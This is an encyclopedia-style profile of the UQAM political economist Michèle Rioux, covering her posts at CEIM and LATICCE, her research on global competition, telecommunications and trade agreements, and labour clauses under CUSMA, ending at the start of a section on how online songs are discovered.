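# Michèle Rioux: career and research of a political economist at UQAM

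## Education, university posts and the research centre CEIM

Michèle Rioux is a political economist at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), a public French-language university. Her field is international political economy, the study of how states, firms and international institutions shape the world economy and how it shapes them. An economist might ask what a tariff does to prices, while a political economist also asks which government had the power to impose it, which companies lobbied for it and whether a trade agreement allows it.

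The Institut d'études internationales de Montréal (IEIM), which groups UQAM's research units on world affairs, listed her subjects in a 2016 biographical note as international organisations and global governance, transnational firms and competition, telecommunications and the information society, and economic integration. The list predates LATICCE, the laboratory she directs on the discoverability of cultural works, which is how likely people are to come across a work online, whether or not they are looking for it.

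### Early posts at UQAM

Rioux's published author notes and institutional biographies do not give her degrees, thesis subject or supervisor. Her work at UQAM goes back at least to December 1999, when the Groupe de recherche sur l'intégration continentale (GRIC) issued her *Vers un droit mondial de la concurrence*, a paper on the idea of a worldwide competition law. GRIC, a group in the political science department, studied how neighbouring economies integrate through trade and investment agreements. By August 2001 Rioux was a GRIC researcher, according to the title page of the working paper *Globalisation et concurrence*.

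CEIM, the research centre that Rioux later directed, opened in 2001 as the Centre études internationales et mondialisation. Under that name, it published her *Penser la concurrence dans le contexte de la globalisation économique* (2001). It later became the Centre d'études sur l'intégration et la mondialisation.

When the journal *Études internationales* published Rioux's *Globalisation économique et concurrence* in March 2002, she was a *chargée de cours* (a lecturer hired course by course), research director at CEIM and coordinator of GRIC. In an October 2002 paper on North American telecommunications, she kept both research roles but signed as *professeure associée*. In Quebec, this title usually means an affiliation with a department, not the permanent rank that English speakers call associate professor, which is *professeure agrégée*. Rioux signed as *professeure associée* again in an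 undated article on telecommunications, where she was also listed as director of a project on information and communication technologies.

Rioux probably became a regular professor between late 2002 and 2009, though none of these notes includes the year. From 2009 to 2012 she was director of graduate studies in the political science department, a job that departments normally give to one of their own professors.

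That post is mostly administrative, but it gives the director some influence over admissions and courses. Under the current rules in UQAM's *Guide du programme de maîtrise en science politique* (2025), the director of the master's programme runs it day to day, represents it in the university's governing bodies and chairs two committees. One has three professors besides the director and handles admissions and the assessment of student files. The other adds four students to that group and deals with the programme's structure, including which courses to adopt or drop. The rules may have differed in Rioux's time, though the current director's term is three years, as hers was.

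She became director of CEIM in October 2011, while she was still running graduate studies. By 2021 she was a full professor (*professeure titulaire*).

### What CEIM does

CEIM studies the political economy of economic integration and globalisation. Its members include political scientists, economists, lawyers, sociologists, geographers and public administration specialists from several Quebec universities, among them Laval, Sherbrooke and Bishop's.

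In her foreword to CEIM's *Rapport d'activités 2017-2019*, Rioux wrote that the world has passed from international interdependence to interconnection, and that researchers need a new paradigm to deal with it. Interdependence describes national economies that trade with one another across borders, with governments bargaining over what crosses. In an interconnected economy, production chains and electronic commerce run through many countries at once, and one country's rules affect markets in others. The foreword to CEIM's report for 2020–2021 added that national, regional and international institutions often fit this economy badly, and that the mismatch breeds conflict. These claims set out a research programme, which a director's foreword is not the place to test, but they explain why one centre studies subjects as different as labour clauses in trade agreements and the recommendation of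 French-language songs.

Much of the centre's activity is public teaching. Each August it ran a summer school on trade negotiations, held for the fifth time in 2017. In the winter and spring of 2018 it held seminars on Canada's trade strategy, with sessions on the troubled North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Canada's agreement with the European Union and the new Trans-Pacific Partnership. In February 2019 it held two more seminars, which took participants through the text of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020. The organisers called the agreement "ALENA 2.0", after NAFTA's French initials.

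This work moved online because of the pandemic. In June 2020 CEIM and a trade and investment centre at Université Laval began a series of web conferences on globalisation in the crisis, and they had held seven by the end of April 2021. Rioux took part in the first three. In November 2020 she also joined the economist James Galbraith on a panel about the economic effects of the American presidential election.

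### The observatories and the people who run them

Most of CEIM's research units cover a region. It has observatories for the Americas, East Asia (set up in 2013) and Eurasia, and in 2017–2019 it added a centre on Africa, Cap-Afriques. GRIC, where Rioux began, is now also one of the units. LATICCE, founded in 2017, deals with an industry and a technology rather than a region.

Each CEIM unit has its own head and audience. The Observatoire des Amériques follows trade and political negotiations in the hemisphere, holds lunchtime talks and publishes a peer-reviewed electronic bulletin, the *Chronique des Amériques*, in several languages. The East Asia observatory organises theme days on single countries with the help of diplomatic missions; in 2019 they covered Vietnam and Japan. CEIM's management supervises the units' shared research programme, which sets out objectives and divides the work.

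In 2020–2021, Edison Barreto headed the Americas observatory, Éric Mottet headed the East Asian one, and Charlie Mballa headed Cap-Afriques. Gilbert Gagné, a political scientist at Bishop's University, headed GRIC, and a team of three ran the Eurasia observatory until Jean Lévesque took over in June 2021. Rioux headed both the centre and one of its units, LATICCE.

Rioux ran the centre with others. From 2017 to 2019 Christian Deblock, a political scientist at UQAM, was in charge of research, a role close to the one Rioux had in 2002. The two had worked together for a long time by then. She thanked him in her papers of 2001 and 2002, which makes him an early reader of her work but not necessarily her thesis supervisor. On 1 January 2019 Stéphane Paquin, a professor at the École nationale d'administration publique, Quebec's school of public administration, became scientific director. By 2020–2021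 the management consisted of Rioux as general director, Paquin, and Éric Boulanger as deputy director, with Mathieu Arès of the Université de Sherbrooke in charge of the centre's periodical bulletins. Deblock remained a member of the research team.

### Size and funding

For 2017–2019, CEIM counted 40 regular and 15 affiliated researchers, 67 scientific activities and 75 publications. The regular researchers form a network and generally hold their posts in university departments, not at CEIM. The centre's publication list for the period includes books with Routledge and McGill-Queen's University Press, magazine articles and short research notes by students, so not all 75 publications are peer-reviewed.

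Students make up a large part of the centre. Another 25 students worked under research contracts in those years, 8 more came as interns, and CEIM paid out 26 bursaries. Some kept working with Rioux. Guy-Philippe Wells, a singer and former adviser to the Quebec premier Lucien Bouchard, was writing a doctorate on the internet, culture and competition when he co-authored *Culture en réseaux* (2018) with her. The third author, Destiny Tchéhouali, had been a postdoctoral researcher at CEIM in 2016 and by 2026 was a UQAM professor with a UNESCO chair.

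The money came almost entirely from grants for particular projects. These were the largest in the 2017–2019 accounts:

| Funder | Purpose | Years | Canadian dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (federal) | Global governance and the paths that regulation takes | 2013–2019 | 371,999 |
| Fonds de recherche du Québec – Société et culture (FRQSC) | Team grant on the trade policies of the United States, Canada and Mexico | 2014–2018 | 348,872 |
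| FRQSC and Quebec's culture ministry | Measuring the discoverability of Quebec music and audiovisual works | 2017–2020 | 213,849 |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | Public consultations on socially responsible trade policy | 2017–2018 | 200,000 |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | International conference on the same subject | 2019 | 111,000 |
| Canadian Internet Registration Authority | Visibility of French-language Canadian content | 2018–2019 | 43,250 |

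Three smaller grants bring the external total to about $1.35 million. This covers more than two years, because several of the grants started well before 2017 or continued after 2019. A little over half went to the two broad programmes on governance and trade policy. The rest went to trade and labour (about $311,000) and online culture (about $322,000), so LATICCE was already receiving as much outside money as the labour project within two years of its founding.

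UQAM's own contribution was small. In the same accounts, its faculty of political science and law gave $17,500, including $10,000 that came with formal recognition of the centre. In 2020 the faculty renewed that recognition until 2023, at $10,000 a year. With so little core funding, CEIM has to keep winning competitive grants. The most important is the FRQSC team grant, because it funds the group rather than a single study. Deblock was the lead applicant on two consecutive team grants, from 2011 to 2019. Rioux was director of CEIM for nearly all of that time, but she took over as lead applicant only with the next grant, in 2020, leading a team of thirteen from five institutions. That grant funded research on North America's place in a globalisation under strain. CEIM also obtained $105,000 from Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research internships, for work on telecommunications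 and broadcasting policy.

### Revue Interventions économiques

Rioux also directs *Revue Interventions économiques*, an online journal of political economy. Its undated *Contact* page lists her as director, Diane-Gabrielle Tremblay of Université TÉLUQ as co-director, and Deblock, by then professor emeritus, as editor-in-chief in charge of evaluating submissions. Deblock was still a co-director in 2021, so the page probably shows a later division of roles. The federal research council has supported the journal financially.

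The journal and the centre share people and subjects. Tremblay was also a member of LATICCE's team, where she handled the transfer of results to partners in the cultural industries. Rioux edited a special issue in memory of Stephen Clarkson, a Canadian political economist, which CEIM announced for 2019, and the centre planned another issue for autumn 2021 to take stock of its pandemic conferences. This overlap gives CEIM's researchers a ready place to publish, but it also means that the people who organise a conference may run the journal that publishes its papers. This arrangement is common among small academic journals and makes independent refereeing more important.

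### Her posts in 2026

In May 2026 Rioux was a full professor in UQAM's political science department and director of LATICCE. *La découvrabilité en chantier* (2026), LATICCE's programme for a one-day conference in Montreal, lists both titles. She gave a welcome address at the conference and joined two discussions.

Whether she still directs CEIM is less certain. IEIM introduced her as CEIM's director in February 2022, when it announced *Governance Dilemmas in Canada, North America, and Beyond* (2022), a book she co-edited in tribute to Clarkson. The latest dated evidence that she held the post is a September 2022 IEIM leaflet on its research units, which lists her name under CEIM. The leaflet's May 2026 edition (IEIM, 2026) still includes CEIM but names no unit heads.

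The conference programme doesn't mention CEIM, but this is weak evidence that Rioux had stepped down. It was a LATICCE event, so her title there was the natural one to print. Paquin also spoke, and the organisers listed him as a professor at ENAP and director of GÉRIQ, a research group on Quebec and international affairs, without mentioning CEIM. He and Rioux may both have left the centre's management by then, or the organisers may have given each speaker only one affiliation besides the university post. No successor to Rioux at CEIM appears in any of these documents.

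## Competition and telecommunications in a global market

Companies merge, fix prices and divide up customers across borders, while the laws against doing so are nearly all national. Rioux's early research deals with the problems this causes. In *Penser la concurrence dans le contexte de la globalisation économique*, a working paper from August 2001, she asked how international markets can be competitive if national ones are not. She had noted in her 1999 paper that the idea of a worldwide competition law was already in the Havana Charter, the postwar plan for a trade regime that was to replace the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

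### What economists mean by competition

In the 2001 paper, Rioux reviews what economists have meant by "competition" since the late 19th century instead of giving a one-line definition, because each meaning led to a different policy.

She begins with perfect competition, an idealised market in which no buyer or seller acting alone can move the price. Monopoly is its opposite, and the first Canadian and American competition laws targeted cartels and monopolies. In the 1930s Joan Robinson and Edward Chamberlin showed that a market can have many sellers and still not be competitive, because firms advertise, make their products distinctive or coordinate with one another.

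Economists later split over why some firms grow large. Joe Bain and others, whom Rioux groups as the Harvard school, pointed to barriers to entry, which let an established company keep its prices above its costs because newcomers start at a disadvantage. This reasoning was behind strict American merger control in the 1960s and 1970s. Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson viewed large firms more favorably. Dealing with outside suppliers has costs, so a company that buys its supplier may save money. On this view, a competition authority should weigh a merger's efficiency gains against the harm it does, and worry less about the number of competitors left. In the 1980s the Chicago school went further and treated size as a sign of superior efficiency.

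The theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol and two co-authors published in 1982, made monopoly even easier to accept. If a rival with similar costs can enter a market and leave without losing its investment, a monopolist has to charge a competitive price to keep the rival out.

Rioux is unconvinced by the Chicago school, whose influence she calls phenomenal given its lack of empirical support. She adds that no study had confirmed that markets become contestable once institutional barriers are gone. She also cites the Canadian authorities, who found that in most mergers justified partly by efficiency gains, the data did not show that the gains had materialised. This is her best evidence because it concerns real mergers, but it doesn't prove that the gains failed to occur.

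At the end of the paper, Rioux offers her own term, "strategic" competition. She means that companies and governments both compete, often in response to each other, and that their strategies make it impossible to control dominant firms.

### Firms that cross borders and authorities that don't

Transnational firms are companies that produce in several countries. In 1999, their foreign affiliates sold $14 trillion worth of goods and services, twice the value of world exports, according to the United Nations figures Rioux uses. Much of these firms' trade is between their own branches, so managers rather than markets set its terms.

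Economists disagree about why firms expand abroad. Raymond Vernon emphasized innovation, arguing that American companies moved into Europe because they had better technology. Peter Buckley and Mark Casson argued that a firm brings foreign operations in-house when this is cheaper than dealing with outsiders. Stephen Hymer thought that firms first win a dominant position at home and then extend it to other countries. Charles Kindleberger and Richard Caves replied that a foreign entrant can make a market more competitive by breaking up a local monopoly.

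Rioux leans towards Hymer. She doesn't deny the efficiency gains, but she points out that a firm's success ultimately depends on its market share, and that a firm can cut costs in-house and still have market power. She reports that about 70% of cross-border mergers and acquisitions joined companies in the same line of business, and that the 50 largest American transnationals held 63% of American direct investment abroad in 1995. The merger figure supports her view better, because the investment figure measures who invests, and a very large investor may still face strong rivals in each market where it sells.

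Governments respond by relaxing the rules for their own companies while pursuing foreign companies harder. They relax the rules because a firm that dominates a national market looks small in a world market, and because each government suspects the others of leniency.

The clearest example is export cartels, in which companies agree on prices or quantities only for their foreign customers. Governments tend to exempt cartels formed at home, whose victims live elsewhere, and prosecute those formed abroad. In the *Woodpulp* case of 1985, the European Community pursued American, Canadian and Scandinavian producers, and its court held that an American law allowing export cartels gave them no immunity. Canada has resisted proposals to end such exemptions, partly because it exports so many raw materials.

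### The impossible triangle

Rioux describes the political problem as an "impossible triangle". Governments want free markets, international cooperation and national sovereignty, but she argues that they can have any two only at the expense of the third.

| What governments keep | What they give up | Where Rioux sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation and sovereignty | Free markets | A planned economy with managed trade, which she rules out as far from any current option |
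| Cooperation and free markets | Sovereignty | The European approach, with supranational institutions to enforce common rules |
| Free markets and sovereignty | Close cooperation | The American approach and most of the world economy, with minimal rules and codes of conduct |

The triangle is a useful way to sort the options, but Rioux calls it schematic, and the European case doesn't fit its row very well. In her conclusion she writes that the European approach restricts markets as well as sovereignty, so Europe gives up some of both to have more of the triangle's third element.

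Rioux listed remedies that others had proposed and didn't add her own. They were an international antitrust authority with a common code, an office that would oblige states to act against export cartels and abuses of dominance, and an agreement among willing members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that national authorities would apply. The United States preferred to rely on existing national laws. Rioux thought regional agreements seemed the most promising place to experiment, though someone would later have to reconcile different regions' rules. In the 2002 journal version, she described the situation as an "institutional vacuum".

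Nothing has really filled the vacuum. WTO members dropped competition policy from the Doha Round negotiations in 2004, and competition authorities have since cooperated mainly through bilateral agreements and the International Competition Network, a voluntary body founded in 2001. This arrangement is close to the American option in Rioux's triangle.

### From telephone monopolies to the 1997 agreement

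Rioux tested these ideas by studying telecommunications. For most of the 20th century, each country had a nationally regulated telephone monopoly, public or private. The usual reasons, according to Rioux (2002) in *Intégration, concurrence et gouvernance dans le secteur des télécommunications*, were that a single large network was cheaper to run and technically easier to keep in order, and that profits from some services could pay for basic service to everyone. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) set the standards and rules for connecting the national networks.

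The United States was the first to break with this model. It allowed competition in long-distance calls in 1978 and broke up AT&T, its dominant telephone company, in 1984. Rioux and Peyron explain in *L'ALENA et la nouvelle gouvernance des télécommunications* that this created a problem abroad, because competing American companies now had to connect with foreign monopolies under international rules written only for monopolies. After several failed attempts to change these rules through the ITU, American negotiators turned to trade agreements, first with Canada and Mexico and then at the WTO.

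Canada moved later and more gradually. It opened long-distance service to competition in 1992 and local service in 1998, when it also ended Teleglobe's monopoly on overseas calls. Rioux ties this change to Canada's turn towards free trade with the United States, and to American competition that was already drawing traffic away from Canadian networks.

The WTO's agreement on basic telecommunications followed in 1997. Noam and Drake's *The 1997 WTO Agreement on Telecommunications* describes it as 55 national lists of commitments, covering 69 governments, made under the WTO's existing agreement on services rather than in a separate treaty. Each list sets out what a government will open to foreign companies. Many governments also promised to stop dominant operators from abusing their position, for instance by refusing to connect a rival. The ITU estimated that the markets covered generated $550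 billion in 1995, 91% of the world's telecommunications revenue.

Charlene Barshefsky, the acting US trade representative, said that "market opening, deregulation, and competition" had replaced a century of monopolies, according to *Global Telecommunications Rules* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### The fallacy of the unregulated market

Rioux went on to attack this kind of optimism. In *Fallacies of Global Unregulated Markets*, Rioux (2005) used telecommunications to argue against the idea of a world market without regulation. *Global regulation* (van der Pijl, Assassi and Wigan, 2004), a collection of papers from a May 2003 conference at the University of Sussex, includes her chapter. Her evidence from Canada and the United States is in the October 2002 paper.

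She writes there that policymakers had assumed open markets would bring many operators, easy entry and well-informed customers. They expected that regulators could then step back, dominant companies would lose their power and service would reach everyone. Rioux thinks the economics of networks works against this. A network is very expensive to build and costs almost nothing to use, so a bigger company has lower costs per customer. Each new subscriber also makes the network more valuable to the others. The first company to grow large therefore has a lead that is hard to overcome, and little reason to connect rivals to its network.

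Regulators also stayed involved, and Rioux was right that what people called deregulation was mostly a new kind of regulation. The American law of 1996 let the regional telephone companies sell long-distance service once they had met 14 conditions for opening their local networks. The long-distance companies accused them of refusing to open up, while the regional companies complained that the long-distance companies didn't want to negotiate. In Canada the federal regulator, the CRTC, supervised the terms on which companies connected their networks and treated the old monopolies more strictly than newcomers. More than 129 countries set up independent telecommunications regulators during the 1990s, according to Rodine-Hardy in *Global Markets and Government Regulation in Telecommunications*.

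Her most striking evidence is the wave of mergers. The AT&T break-up had left seven regional companies. One of them, SBC, bought two others for a total of $79 billion. Bell Atlantic, also one of the seven, absorbed another and then merged with GTE to form Verizon. In Canada, Bell Canada's parent company BCE bought Teleglobe, the television network CTV and the newspaper *The Globe and Mail* in 2000. The Competition Bureau contested none of the Canadian telecommunications mergers. It reasoned, in line with the theory of contestable markets, that foreign companies, cable operators and internet providers would keep the merged firms in check.

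Rivals of the old Canadian monopolies had about 20% of the local market, 35% of long-distance and 50% of international calls. Rioux calls this a small share, but half of the international market isn't small, and 20% of the local market could be seen as quick progress, since local service had been open only since 1998. The long-distance figure supports her argument better, because that market had been open since 1992.

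The merged companies' promises had also included voice, data and video over fast global networks. Rioux concludes that they didn't deliver. BCE gave up on Teleglobe about two years after buying it, and the global alliances of the 1990s broke up or changed hands. I think this was partly due to the collapse of telecommunications shares after 2000, which hurt small companies as well as large ones. Still, the authorities had accepted the mergers partly because of these promises, so the failure counts against their judgment.

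### Lower prices, wider access and voluntary cooperation

The best argument against Rioux is that customers gained. Yves Rabeau, also of UQAM, writes in IRPP's *The Schumpeterian wave in telecommunications* that users enjoyed substantial price cuts and many new services. Rioux's merger tables list who bought whom but not what customers paid, so they can't refute his claim. But Rabeau doesn't think the market did well on its own. Companies wasted enormous sums building duplicate networks, and he believes regulators could have prevented much of this by promoting shared capacity when they issued permits.

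Access also widened, but unevenly. Dwayne Winseck, whose work Rioux cites on Canadian telecommunications, found that WTO agreements increased access to telephone services and the internet mainly for high-end users in North America, Europe and Japan, and in a few business centres elsewhere. Later European experience also supports Rioux's view of concentration. In *The Public Choice View at the "Deregulation" Movement*, Trubnikov (2019) concludes that liberalisation there produced an oligopoly, a market controlled by a few large companies. Lower prices and high concentration can coexist, at least for a time, so neither side's evidence rules out the other's.

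A second objection is that national authorities can cooperate well enough without global rules. They already take one another's interests into account under a principle called comity, and sometimes help enforce one another's laws. In 2000 the American and European authorities both opposed WorldCom's purchase of Sprint. Rioux acknowledges this case but answers that cooperation is voluntary, so nothing guarantees agreement next time. In July 2001 the European Union blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the United States had allowed it.

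The authorities in that example disagreed, but they did not fail to control the companies. The stricter authority prevailed, as it had when Europe blocked a Franco-Italian group's purchase of the aircraft maker de Havilland, which Canada had approved. For large mergers, overlapping national laws may therefore give more protection than Rioux feared. Export cartels are a better argument for common rules, because the government best placed to investigate them has an interest in leaving them alone, and the customers may live in a country whose authority is too weak to act.

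Rioux later applied these questions to the internet, including in a book chapter on the rival institutions that seek to regulate it. In *Concurrence et Institutions*, a call for papers for a special issue of *Revue Interventions économiques*, Rioux and Wells argue that trade agreements and digital technology require scholars to rethink competition. The call is undated, but Rioux signed it as director of CEIM, so she was still working on competition at least ten years after her 2001 paper.

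## Trade agreements, labour rights and Canadian political economy

Rioux wrote about trade agreements well before her papers on competition. In 1992, when NAFTA was still a plan, she and Deblock published an article on whether it was a way for the United States to counter its economic decline. Many people then feared that the world would split into closed trading blocs. Her later work on trade starts from the idea in CEIM's reports that the world has moved from interdependence to interconnection.

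### What interconnection means

In an interconnected economy, a carmaker may design a vehicle in one country, buy the parts in five others and rely on data that constantly crosses borders. Interdependent countries usually bargain over lower tariffs, but these are of limited help to such a company if each country has its own safety tests, licences and data rules.

Interconnection also differs from integration, which draws neighbouring economies into a single economic space. In *De l’intégration à l’interconnexion*, Deblock and Dagenais (2015) use "interconnection" for agreements that link economies that are often very far apart, and give the Trans-Pacific Partnership as their example.

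An agreement built for interconnection therefore deals with rules inside each country as well as at the border. The main tool is regulatory cooperation, in which governments accept each other's product tests, consult each other before adopting a rule or make their standards compatible. NAFTA, in force from 1994, treated differences between national rules mainly as barriers to trade. Its successor, CUSMA (called the USMCA in the United States), includes provisions on compatible rules throughout the text and a separate chapter on good regulatory practices, such as letting the public comment on draft rules. Under certain conditions, one government can bring a formal dispute against another for ignoring that chapter.

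The change is one of degree, because NAFTA already covered services, investment, intellectual property and telecommunications. CUSMA still joins three neighbours, so it combines integration with interconnection.

### NAFTA's disappointing record

*L'ALENA conjugué au passé, au présent et au futur*, edited by Rioux, Deblock and Viau (2015), collects extracts from about 25 years of research at CEIM and GRIC. Rioux, a professor at UQAM since 2006 according to her author note, wrote the conclusion and co-wrote the introduction with Laurent Viau, a UQAM political science graduate.

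In the introduction, they contrast "negative" integration, which removes barriers, with "positive" integration, in which countries build common institutions, as in the European Union. NAFTA was negative integration, close to the American option in Rioux's "impossible triangle".

Rioux and Viau call the results under NAFTA disappointing. The three economies grew, but they did not converge as expected, and the gains were not widely shared. The governments also tended to deal with one another in pairs. Canada began to require visas from Mexican visitors and negotiated the management of its border with the United States alone. The introduction repeats a criticism from earlier CEIM work, that free trade without an industrial policy leaves Canada to suffer economic changes it could have steered. Rioux and Viau are summarising other studies here and don't measure how much of the poor record is due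 to NAFTA. China's rise, which they also mention, is an obvious alternative explanation.

The Free Trade Area of the Americas, a plan to extend the model to the rest of the hemisphere, stalled at a summit in Argentina in 2005. Rioux thought its negotiators had treated social policy, the environment and human rights as secondary to trade. She warned that competition between national systems could worsen working conditions, and that an agreement bringing growth without social justice may lose its legitimacy.

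### Asking Canadians about responsible trade

Labour clauses are one response to this problem. In a typical clause, each government promises to respect basic rights at work, such as the right to form a union, and to enforce its own labour laws. If it fails, its partners can complain, and under the strongest clauses they can restrict its exports.

CEIM consulted Canadians about such clauses in 2017. UQAM's *Canadians invited to give their views on Canada’s international trade policy* lists two other instruments under discussion. One would make the lower tariffs that Canada grants developing countries depend on respect for workers' rights. The other would ban imports made with forced labour or the worst forms of child labour. Canada banned imports of goods made with forced labour in July 2020 because CUSMA required it.

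After an online survey, the team held sessions in six cities, from Halifax to Vancouver. Rioux wrote the report with Sylvain Zini, an economist and political scientist who teaches at UQAM. The report is dated December 2017, and CEIM released it on 26 January 2018. In one of their ten recommendations, Rioux and Zini said Canada should demand stronger labour commitments from its trading partners. They also recommended changes to Canadian law, stronger enforcement of existing provisions and new institutions.

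An international conference followed in Montreal on 27 and 28 February 2019. CEIM had planned a book called *Pour une politique commerciale socialement responsable*, but it came out in 2021 as *Vers une politique commerciale socialement responsable dans un contexte de tensions commerciales*. Zini, Éric Boulanger and Rioux edited it. Rioux and Zini wrote the conclusion, where they respond to their critics, and the chapter presenting their report. Most of the other chapters are by outside academics, trade unionists and members of the project team.

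In *Sylvain Zini et al, dir, Vers une politique commerciale socialement responsable*, a review for a Quebec law journal, Huckel-Fidalgo (2022) considers the book a realistic road map but asks why the recommendations leave out the environment and Indigenous rights, as several of the contributors do. Robert Finbow, a political scientist at Dalhousie University, sees the recommendations as a bare minimum. Anil Hira of Simon Fraser University notes that the report has no strategy for winning over companies. Gavin Fridell of Saint Mary's University calls the opposite complaint, that labour clauses deprive poor countries of their comparative advantage, a red herring.

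Angelo DiCaro, research director of the union Unifor, raised the most serious doubt when he asked whether an economy as small as Canada's could start a reform of world trade policy. Later events support his doubt, since Canada's strongest labour clause came from American politicians.

### How the rapid response mechanism works

In an article in *From Linkages to Disconnects*, Rioux and L’Homme (2026) examine CUSMA's rapid response labour mechanism. NAFTA had only a side agreement on labour. Complaints under it targeted governments, took three to five years and never led to sanctions. In 2019 Democrats in the US House of Representatives refused to ratify CUSMA without better enforcement, which led to the mechanism. Canada copied the American arrangement with Mexico but has made little use of it.

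The mechanism covers two rights, freedom of association and collective bargaining, and it applies to individual workplaces. In the American version, a union, a worker or an advocacy group files a complaint. The US Trade Representative has 30 days to judge whether it is credible, and Mexico then has 10 days to decide whether to investigate. The company gets 45 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the United States can raise tariffs on its goods or block them, and the company can't appeal. These penalties can come about 115 days after the complaint.

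The first case, in 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, where someone had destroyed ballots during a vote on the union contract. Within about four months, the workers voted again under independent monitoring and rejected the contract. They later elected an independent union. In a January 2025 case, a glass company agreed to pay the wages and bonuses it owed, rehire workers it had dismissed for supporting a union, and stay neutral in union matters.

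By that month the United States had opened more than thirty cases, and its labour department estimated that over 42,000 workers had benefited directly. The department helps run the mechanism, so its estimate isn't independent. The effect on Mexican unions as a whole is also hard to isolate, because Mexico was reforming its labour law at the same time to eliminate employer-controlled unions.

Few cases have gone to an independent panel. Rioux and L'Homme take this as a sign of cooperation, but companies may also settle because they can't risk losing the American market. In 2024, Mexico won the first case to reach a panel, which concerned the San Martín mine. In July 2025, a panel found for the first time that a Mexican workplace had denied its workers' rights.

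### Worker protection or protectionism

The Silao case is a good answer to the old objection that nobody enforced labour clauses. The objection that these clauses serve protectionism is harder to answer, and Rioux and L'Homme accept much of it. Higher labour costs in Mexico make American factories more competitive, and Rioux and L'Homme report that Donald Trump's trade advisers admitted wanting to bring car production back to the United States this way. The rules also favour the United States and Canada. Mexico can complain about an American or Canadian workplace only if the workplace has violated an order that its own country's labour authorities are already enforcing, and only after any court challenges are over. Mexico therefore loses the speed that makes the mechanism useful.

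They add that American officials don't fully explain how they choose cases, which leaves room for lobbying, and that investigations take up the time of Mexican inspectors who could be working on wider problems. The mechanism works best where unions are already well organised.

They reply that the clause has improved conditions for Mexican workers and is also "structurally biased" towards American trade interests. They want more transparency, fairer enforcement and less of a burden on Mexico, and they expect Mexico to ask for more equal access. They think the value of any labour clause depends on how well workers can organise and bargain for themselves.

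This position is persuasive because two very different governments have used the same clause. The Biden administration used it in a worker-centred trade policy. Trump's administration has opened six cases since his re-election while favouring deregulation at home and cutting funding for monitoring labour rights abroad. Rioux and L'Homme conclude that labour clauses are fragile and often give way to power politics. Their evidence for a protectionist effect is weaker than their evidence for a protectionist motive. They say sanctions "might" discourage investment in Mexico, but they give no investment figures, and few Mexican companies have been targets.

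### CUSMA under review

Rioux also wrote a chapter on CUSMA and regional competitiveness with Brice Armel Simeu, who had studied American and European antitrust action against the internet giants. "Recalibrating regional integration in a fractured world" came out in March 2025 in a companion volume on North American trade, according to IEIM's *Articles scientifiques*.

Regional competitiveness is a common argument for keeping CUSMA. *Why the USMCA Matters for North America's Economic Future* (2026), from ITIF, an American technology policy institute, calls on the three countries to renew the agreement so that together they can compete with China. Rioux and L'Homme are more sceptical in the 2026 article. They see the United States using the labour mechanism to move factories north, which makes one member more competitive at another's expense.

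NAFTA had no end date, but CUSMA expires in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it, and it required them to hold a joint review in 2026. Brookings' *When dispute settlement falters* calls this "replacing durability with conditionality". *USMCA Review 2026*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the review would probably become a high-stakes negotiation, with American demands on migration, drug trafficking and defence. In June the Trump administration announced new tariffs that included Canada and Mexico, and National Review's *Trump’s Replacement Tariffs Will Have Unintended Consequences for USMCA* (2026) called the outlook for North American trade the grimmest ever. The review period opened on 1 July, and in mid-July ITIF was still calling for renewal. Without an extension, the agreement stays in force until 2036 and the governments meet every year to reconsider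 it, although any of them can leave on six months' notice.

The tariffs complicate the interconnection thesis. Production chains still cross the borders, but governments are again bargaining over what passes through them. Rioux and L'Homme acknowledge this change, writing that security and rivalry with China now shape trade policy more than liberal principles do.

### Ostry, Polanyi Levitt and Clarkson

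Rioux has also written about the economists and political scientists who studied these problems before her. *Deux économistes à contre-courant* (2018), which she wrote with the CEIM researcher Hughes Brisson, is about two Canadian women, Sylvia Ostry and Kari Polanyi Levitt. Ostry, an economist, ran Statistics Canada and later represented Canada in the talks that led to the WTO. Polanyi Levitt, a political economist, is known for her work on foreign companies in Canada and on development in the Caribbean.

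Ostry worked on the rules of world trade, as Rioux does, but her influence on Rioux's labour research is hard to see. The 2026 article cites neither Ostry nor Polanyi Levitt, though some of its vocabulary goes back to Polanyi Levitt's father, Karl Polanyi. He argued that economies had always been embedded in social life until the attempt to let markets run themselves separated the two. Rioux and L'Homme call the rapid response mechanism an "embedded" link between trade and labour because it ties market access to the treatment of workers.

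Rioux and Brisson returned to Polanyi Levitt in *Kari Polanyi Levitt and Canadian Political Economy* (2022), a short book based on interviews and reading over a ten-year project. The book presents her conviction that sophisticated technology won't solve today's problems, and that people have to ask how they want to live together and put the economy back under society's control. It is openly a tribute, so it isn't the place to look for criticism of her ideas. Labour clauses are a modest version of her programme, since they leave the market in place and set conditions for taking part in it.

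Stephen Clarkson, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, spent more than forty years studying how economic change affected the way Canada and North America are governed. *Governance Dilemmas in Canada, North America, and Beyond* (2022) applies his themes to newer trade agreements. Rioux edited the book with Alejandro Angel, Marjorie Griffin Cohen and Daniel Drache, so most of its arguments are the contributors'. Her short piece on Clarkson, "Clarksonian Mega-Challenges for Canada and North America", dates from December 2017.

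Both of Rioux's 2022 tributes are in English. In his preface to the 2015 book on NAFTA, Clarkson had argued that each stage of North American integration depends on the balance of power left by the one before. This fits Rioux's habit of explaining trade agreements through their history. He also called CEIM and GRIC one of Quebec's best-kept secrets and regretted that English-speaking Canadian academics hardly knew their work.

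## Online culture, recommendation algorithms and AI

Trade agreements treat songs and films as goods and services, while many governments also want to protect them as culture. In 2005, UNESCO's member states adopted a convention recognising their right to support their own cultural industries. In a 2015 report for France, Rioux studied how well the convention worked online. She found an imbalance between national and foreign works on streaming services, and concluded that states needed new guidelines for applying the convention online. After presenting the report in Europe, she worried about how laws written for radio and television would be adapted, and decided to set up LATICCE.

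### How people come across a song

Suppose a young singer in Montreal releases a song in French. People can find it on Spotify only if it is in the catalogue, which Rioux's team calls presence. Presence alone doesn't help much, because the catalogue has tens of millions of tracks. The song becomes visible when Spotify puts it where people will see it without searching, such as a playlist of the week's new releases. The last step is recommendation, when software picks the song for a particular listener based on what that person has played before.

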